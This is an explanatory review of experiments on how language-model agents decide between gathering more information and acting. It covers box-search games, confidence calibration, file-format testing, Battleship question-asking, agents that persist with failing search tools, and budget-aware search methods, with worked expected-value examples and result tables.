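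The second click experiment also supports the approach, since the model predicted in advance that people would search in a different order depending on the map. However, the model did not predict the preference for thinking forward, and it fitted the clicks much better once the researchers had added it. They suggest that it is easier to imagine what an action leads to than what could have led to a result. This is plausible, but it remains a guess until someone measures the effort of thinking in each direction.

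Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, leave themselves less freedom by using a fixed rule to value planning time. In their model, the reward given up during a step of planning equals the time the step takes multiplied by the average reward that the agent earns per unit of time. The agent takes another step only if the expected improvement in its choice is larger than the reward given up. They used simulations to reproduce known findings, such as shallower planning under time pressure, and ran no new experiment. An experiment could test the rule's prediction that, if a step takes one second and two people face the same choice, someone who earns 2 points a second should stop planning sooner than someone who earns 1.

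Limited resources are a much worse explanation for why people avoid news. They can explain why someone doesn't read a free report, because reading takes effort. But they can't explain why she would pay not to receive it, or why she would avoid it more when she dreads the result more, unless fear is counted as part of the effort. Counting fear this way relies on a different explanation, that beliefs are pleasant or painful in themselves.

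Researchers could test the resource account directly by charging a fee for clicks. Suppose a participant behaves as if each click costs 3 points when the fee is 1, so that her own effort accounts for the other 2. When the fee rises to 4, she should behave as if each click costs 6. If the researcher has to change the effort estimate of 2 whenever the fee or the map changes, the model only describes her clicks. At present, such a test would work better for group averages than for individuals, because the scores Witte and colleagues measured for the same person changed so much in six weeks.

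## Do language-model agents know when to look and when to act?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching the web or running code, and reads the result. Like the student with the used car, it must decide whether to look further or act, and an experimenter can state the price of each look in the agent's instructions. New models appear every few months, so a score from 2025 or early 2026 is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

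### Checking a box or committing to it

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave three tasks to Qwen3-8B, a small open model that can either respond at once or write out its reasoning first. In all three, a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and every look multiplies the reward by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a right answer after two looks is worth 0.81.

The first task is a variant of Weitzman's search problem in which exactly one box contains a prize. The agent can check a box or end the game by committing to one. Ding and colleagues state that the agent should commit to the most likely box if its probability of containing the prize is above the discount factor γ, and otherwise check that box.

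Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 0.9. Committing to the first box is worth 0.5. If the agent checks it and finds it empty, one more check will show which of the other two has the prize, so continuing is worth 0.9. Checking the first box is therefore worth:

0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.855

If γ is 0.4, an agent that finds the first box empty should commit to the second, which now has a probability of 0.6. Checking first then has an expected value of 0.4 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.32. Committing at once has an expected value of 0.5, so the agent should do that instead.

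It is always right to commit when the probability is above γ, because checking first multiplies the reward by γ and so can't be worth more than γ. But with three or more boxes, it is sometimes right to commit at a lower probability. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and γ is 0.5, committing is better because it is worth 0.4 and checking is worth 0.35, but the rule recommends checking. Ding and colleagues scored the agent against an exact calculation that avoids this error. The table gives the results of 100 games with three boxes.

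| Condition | Games that followed the best plan | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no written reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, written reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no written reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities and written reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best plan | 100% | 0.649 |

In the first two rows, no agent could reliably follow the best plan without knowing which box was most likely, so those results are not evidence of poor reasoning. The third and fourth rows are a fairer test. In one game, boxes A, B and C had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ was 0.2. Without written reasoning, the agent checked A, then B, and then chose C, a plan worth about 0.05 on average. With written reasoning, it calculated that checking B first was worth 0.192 and committing to B was worth 0.68, so it committed to B.

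### Why calibrated confidence matters

In most real tasks, the agent has to estimate the probabilities for itself. In the second task, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 questions from PopQA, a set of questions that includes many little-known facts. It could look up a document once before answering. It should do so if:

γ × P(right after a lookup) > P(right from memory)

Ding and colleagues told the agent how often a lookup led to a right answer, but its chance of being right from memory varied by question. To estimate that chance, they first asked the model how confident it was. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, was 0.618. They then used other questions to measure how often the model was right at each level of stated confidence, and replaced its stated confidence with those success rates, which reduced the error to 0.029.

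An error of 0.618 is large enough to make the comparison useless. An agent that always used the lookup was right 57.8% of the time, and γ ranged from 0.1 to 0.65, so a lookup was worth at most about 0.38 (0.65 × 0.578). If an agent claims a confidence of 0.8 on questions it gets right 20% of the time, it will never look anything up. With the correct confidence of 0.2, it will use the lookup whenever γ is above about 0.35.

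Even a well-calibrated agent must be able to tell easy questions from hard ones. Qwen3-8B answered 22.6% of the questions correctly from memory. If it had stated a confidence of 0.226 every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated but would have treated every question alike. With the accuracies above, such an agent would earn about 0.26 on average.

| Strategy | Questions looked up | Right answers | Average reward |
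|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Agent without written reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Agent with written reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Agent with written reasoning and corrected confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The agent with the most right answers did not earn the highest reward, because it looked up almost everything, even when lookups greatly reduced the reward. Written reasoning improved the reward by 0.039, and using the corrected confidence added another 0.010. The correction also made the agent respond more strongly to γ, so it looked things up less often when each lookup reduced the reward more.

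### Testing a file or running the code

In the third task, the agent has to write code that reads a data file and answers a question about it. The code works only if it uses the right column separator, quotation mark and number of header lines to skip. The file's name gives hints about all three. The agent can test any of them, or run its code and see whether it works. Each test and each run reduces the reward, by amounts that vary between tasks.

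Suppose, to simplify, that the agent's best guess about each of three features is right 67% of the time, so all three are right about 30% of the time. If each test and each run multiplies the reward by 0.9, testing all three features and then running the code is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66. Running the code first, and testing all three only if it fails, is worth 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.9⁵, or 0.68. But if a run reduces the reward as much as four tests do, testing first is worth 0.48 and running first 0.42.

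Ding and colleagues trained one version of the agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns more reward. It learned to test before its first run every time, even when a run reduced the reward less than a test did. They trained another version the same way but also gave it probabilities for each feature, which a small separate model estimated from the file name. This version sometimes ran its code first, and did so more often when runs reduced the reward less relative to tests.

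Averaged over four relative penalties for running code and testing, the reward was 0.259 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.268 when the estimated probabilities were added. Without training, the rewards were 0.229 and 0.240. The gain from the probabilities was statistically significant only in the two settings where a run reduced the reward no more than a single test. A simple rule of running the code first, using the same probabilities, did about as well except when the relative penalty for runs was highest. The trained agent's main advantage was therefore that it needed no separate rule for each setting.

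The quality of the estimates also matters. When Ding and colleagues replaced their 67% accurate estimator with one that was 52% accurate, the reward fell to 0.251. That is less than ordinary reinforcement learning achieved without any estimates, although they describe the method as tolerant of errors. With estimates that were confidently wrong, the reward fell to 0.203.

### Asking and shooting in Battleship

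Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, compared people and language models in a cooperative version of the board game Battleship. A "Captain" has to find four ships hidden on an 8 × 8 grid. The Captain can take at most 40 shots and ask at most 15 yes-or-no questions, and asking a question doesn't use up a shot. A "Spotter", who can see the ships, answers the questions.

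Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. They asked an average of 8.2 questions per game, although unused questions were worth nothing at the end. Leaving questions unused wasn't necessarily a mistake, because typing a question and waiting for the answer took time. Pairs that asked more questions tended to score higher, but they may also have been more careful players in general.

In the computer experiment, Llama-4-Scout, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each played 54 games as Captain, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. Many of the weaker models' questions could not reveal anything, such as whether a ship was in a place whose contents were already known. These made up 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's, compared with 2.8% of people's and 0.2% of GPT-5's.

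Grand and colleagues then added a program that generates many possible boards and gives more weight to those that fit the answers so far. It can help the model in three ways:

- For better questions, the model suggests several, and the program picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
- For better shots, the program picks the square that most often contains a ship on the weighted boards.
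- For better timing, the program asks a question if 0.95 times the expected chance of a hit after the answer is higher than the chance of a hit now.

Suppose one ship square is equally likely to be any of four squares. A shot has a 0.25 chance of hitting it. Asking whether it is among two of the squares raises this chance to 0.5, whatever the answer. The Captain should ask, because 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, which is more than 0.25. As with the test drive, asking helps only if the answer can change what the Captain does next.

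The next table shows how each kind of help affected the targeting score, which is higher when the Captain finds more of the ships and misses less often. The maximum is 1.

| Captain | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| Better questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Better shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Better questions and shots | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
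| Better questions, shots and timing | 0.764 | 0.782 | – |

People scored 0.615. With all three kinds of help, Llama-4-Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5, at about 1% of GPT-5's running cost. Grand and colleagues calculated these win rates by comparing separate games on the same boards and counting a win for whichever Captain sank all the ships in fewer shots.

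Most of the improvement came from better shots. Better questions alone added only 0.026 for Llama-4-Scout and 0.021 for GPT-4o, because the models made poor use of the answers. When the program chose the shots, better questions added 0.056 and 0.026. The timing rule then added another 0.023 and 0.029, but some of that gain may have come from asking more questions. Both models asked 15.0 questions per game under the rule, up from 13.9 for Llama-4-Scout and 11.6 for GPT-4o.

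A program that asked no questions and always shot at the likeliest square scored 0.614, about the same as people. So the high win rates mainly reflect how well the added program calculates. The added program could do this because Grand and colleagues had written a generator of possible boards by hand, which would be much harder for a task with less definite rules. GPT-5 gained little from the help, and they suggest it may already have been using effective strategies of its own.

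Success rates improved similarly in the game Guess Who?, where the player asks eight questions to identify one of 100 characters. Better questions and guesses raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 30% to 72% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 90%. Players had to use all eight questions before guessing, so the game did not test whether they could decide when to stop asking and guess.

### Searching after a source has failed

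An agent that searches the web also has to notice when a source has stopped being useful. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with seven agents, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents answered questions with a search tool and could take up to eight actions. In some runs, the tool returned only irrelevant paragraphs. In others, it failed at first and then recovered, so giving up on it after the first bad result was not always right.

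When asked separately, the agents called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and kept searching on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one of them on its own. When Zhang and colleagues made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

An agent can reasonably keep searching if searches are free and it answers before its actions run out, just as the student may as well use all her inspection vouchers. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at what made agents stop, as well as how often the agents were right. They compared histories of the same length. An agent that follows the evidence should be more likely to stop if every result has been useless than if the latest result is useless but an earlier one helped. The four open models they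 tested were no more likely to stop in the first case than in the second.

Smaller models that were told how many actions they had usually answered on the last one. Doubling the limit from eight to sixteen roughly doubled their use of a failing tool without making them more accurate. A penalty of 0.05 per search, against a reward of 1 for a right answer, did not change this. When told about the penalty, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, whatever it had found. Telling the models to stop after five useless results in a row worked only partly for some and not at all for others.

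Enforcing that rule worked better. After the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the surrounding program allowed it only to answer. This raised every model's success rate when the tool was failing. The rule is a simple version of Wald's test. Five suited this experiment, where a tool that recovered always did so after at most three failures. A real source might recover later, so a designer would have to choose a new limit.

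Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly followed the evidence without help. At the same step, it was about 12 percentage points more likely to stop if the tool had failed from the start than if it had failed only from the third result. It still used up its actions on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. Enforcing the rule raised its success rate with a permanently failing tool from 40% to 51%, but the average gain across all kinds of failure was not statistically significant.

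### Other cases of too much and too little searching

Searching can also make an answer worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (January 2026) reports that searching improved accuracy on questions that had an answer but made models less likely to say when a question had none. The problem was worse in reasoning models, in long conversations and with poor search results. Results that contained evidence against an answer helped models decline to answer.

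Some agents search too little. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested five commercial models in October 2026 on questions that needed a search and questions that did not. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on over 90% of the questions that needed it and 1% of those that did not. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the questions that needed it and often declined to answer instead of searching.

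The two selective models relied partly on wording that referred to time. Without it, their score on questions that needed a search fell from about 0.72 to between 0.57 and 0.58. Pathirage and Srijomkwan therefore avoid concluding that these models know what they don't know. A word like "latest" is often a good reason to search, but an agent that depends on such words will miss changed facts when the question doesn't contain one.

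Some designs try to correct both faults. In the method from *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (February 2026), an agent receives an instruction to stop after several searches in a row have added little, or to continue if recent searches have been useful but the model is not yet confident in the correct answer. The second check requires knowing the correct answer, so it is available in training but not when a user asks something new.

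An agent can also ask its user. Ding and colleagues note that ChatGPT's Deep Research feature always asked one round of clarifying questions before it searched, regardless of how clear the request was. A case study in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (October 2026) has agents choose a supplier without knowing the latest acceptable delivery time. They can search documents for it, ask a person, or do work that doesn't depend on it, so an unanswered question need not stop all progress. The model gpt-6.1-sol carries out each step, but separate rules decide when to search, work or ask, so the case study tests those rules rather than whether the model would ask at the right time by itself.

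### Letting the budget guide the search

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, described in March 2026 a method that changes how an agent searches as its budget runs down. The agent keeps several unfinished lines of research open. After each step, the same language model estimates how much that step has helped and updates the line's value V. The method then chooses a line to continue, with probability proportional to:

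V^(1/r)

Here *r* is the fraction of the budget left, based on whichever limit, search or text, is closer to running out. If one line has a value of 8 and another has 4, the method chooses the first 67% of the time when the budget is full. When a quarter of the budget is left, the exponent is 4 and the method chooses the first 94% of the time. It therefore explores widely at first and later concentrates on the best line it has found.

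Li and colleagues compared their method with running the agent several times independently and taking the most common answer. They tested both on four sets of questions, where each question required several facts. With the model GPT-OSS-20B and at most five tool calls, their method gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time, compared with 19.4% for repeated runs. Repeated runs needed 20 calls to reach 33.4%. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, their method reached 38.6% with five calls, while repeated runs reached only 29.3% with 20.

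A further test with GPT-OSS-20B and ten calls shows which parts of the method helped. Repeated runs were right 26.8% of the time. Keeping several lines open but choosing among them at random lowered this to 21.5%. Adding the estimated values raised it to 30.9%, and adding the budget-dependent exponent raised it to 38.8%. Exploring more widely lowered accuracy until the agent had a way to judge which lines to continue. Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a large enough budget makes their method very likely to reach an answer, but the proof does not guarantee that the answer is right.

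### Estimating uncertainty or reasoning from it?

The box task suggests that agents' main weakness is estimating uncertainty. Qwen3-8B nearly always followed the best plan when it had the probabilities and wrote out its reasoning, but its confidence was badly wrong on PopQA. However, the box task gives every probability and price in one short set of instructions, while real tasks also require an agent to combine what it learns over many steps.

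The game Battleship tests whether agents know when to look and when to act, and the weaker models did poorly. Their instructions included every answer, but they did not work out which squares those answers made likely to contain ships. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related difficulty in agents that start from a wrong hypothesis. When these agents more often opened documents that contradicted the hypothesis, their final answers did not necessarily become more accurate.

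The agents with a failing search tool judged each result correctly but still didn't act on those judgments. Their beliefs about the value of continuing do not fully explain this. Llama-3.1-8B answered at once at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own estimates favoured doing so. Even a running count of useless results did not make the smaller models stop at the right time.

Qwen3-8B took part in both the box task and the failing-tool experiment, so the model alone can't account for the different results. Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests without written reasoning, and Qwen3-8B also failed the box task without it. But even with written reasoning, Qwen3-8B stopped searching no more often after a longer run of tool failures. The larger Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions when the tool had failed for good, which was usually the right time to stop searching. But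 when the tool would have recovered after two failures, it answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

Agents can therefore fail because their confidence estimates are poor or because they ignore those estimates. Better estimates help an agent that already compares the options, as in the question-answering task. An enforced rule is more useful for an agent that ignores its estimates, since better ones would not help it much. GPT-5's results in Battleship and Claude Sonnet 5's results with a failing tool suggest that stronger models have less of both problems, but each result comes from one kind of task.

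### From short tasks to long deployments

These experiments are much shorter than many jobs people now give agents. The file-reading task took about three and a half turns on average, the failing-tool experiment usually allowed eight actions, and a Battleship game had at most 55 questions and shots. Ding and colleagues warn that their tasks are simpler than open-ended work, which has more possible actions, lasts longer and gives noisier feedback. Zhang and colleagues warn that their failures were simulated, whereas real tools may return incomplete or outdated information.

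Short tasks can also mismeasure the value of looking, because each one starts afresh. In Ding and colleagues' task, an agent that tests a file's format uses the result once. In a long project, the same test might help it read a hundred similar files, so testing first could be right even where it was wasteful in the experiment. A habit of checking too much in short tasks may therefore do less harm in long ones.

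Other habits may do more harm. An agent that makes three unnecessary searches whenever a source fails wastes 300 searches in a project with 100 failures. It may also use up time that later parts of the project need, which can't happen when every question has its own budget. The short experiments are good evidence that these faults exist in the models tested, but they can't show how often the faults occur or how much they matter in longer work.

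A more direct test would give an agent the same long project several times, each time stating a different amount of the budget that a search uses. As that amount rose, a good agent would search less, dropping the searches least likely to change what it did next. The experimenter would also have to vary the total budget, because otherwise an agent that always searches until its budget runs out could look as if it were responding to the evidence.
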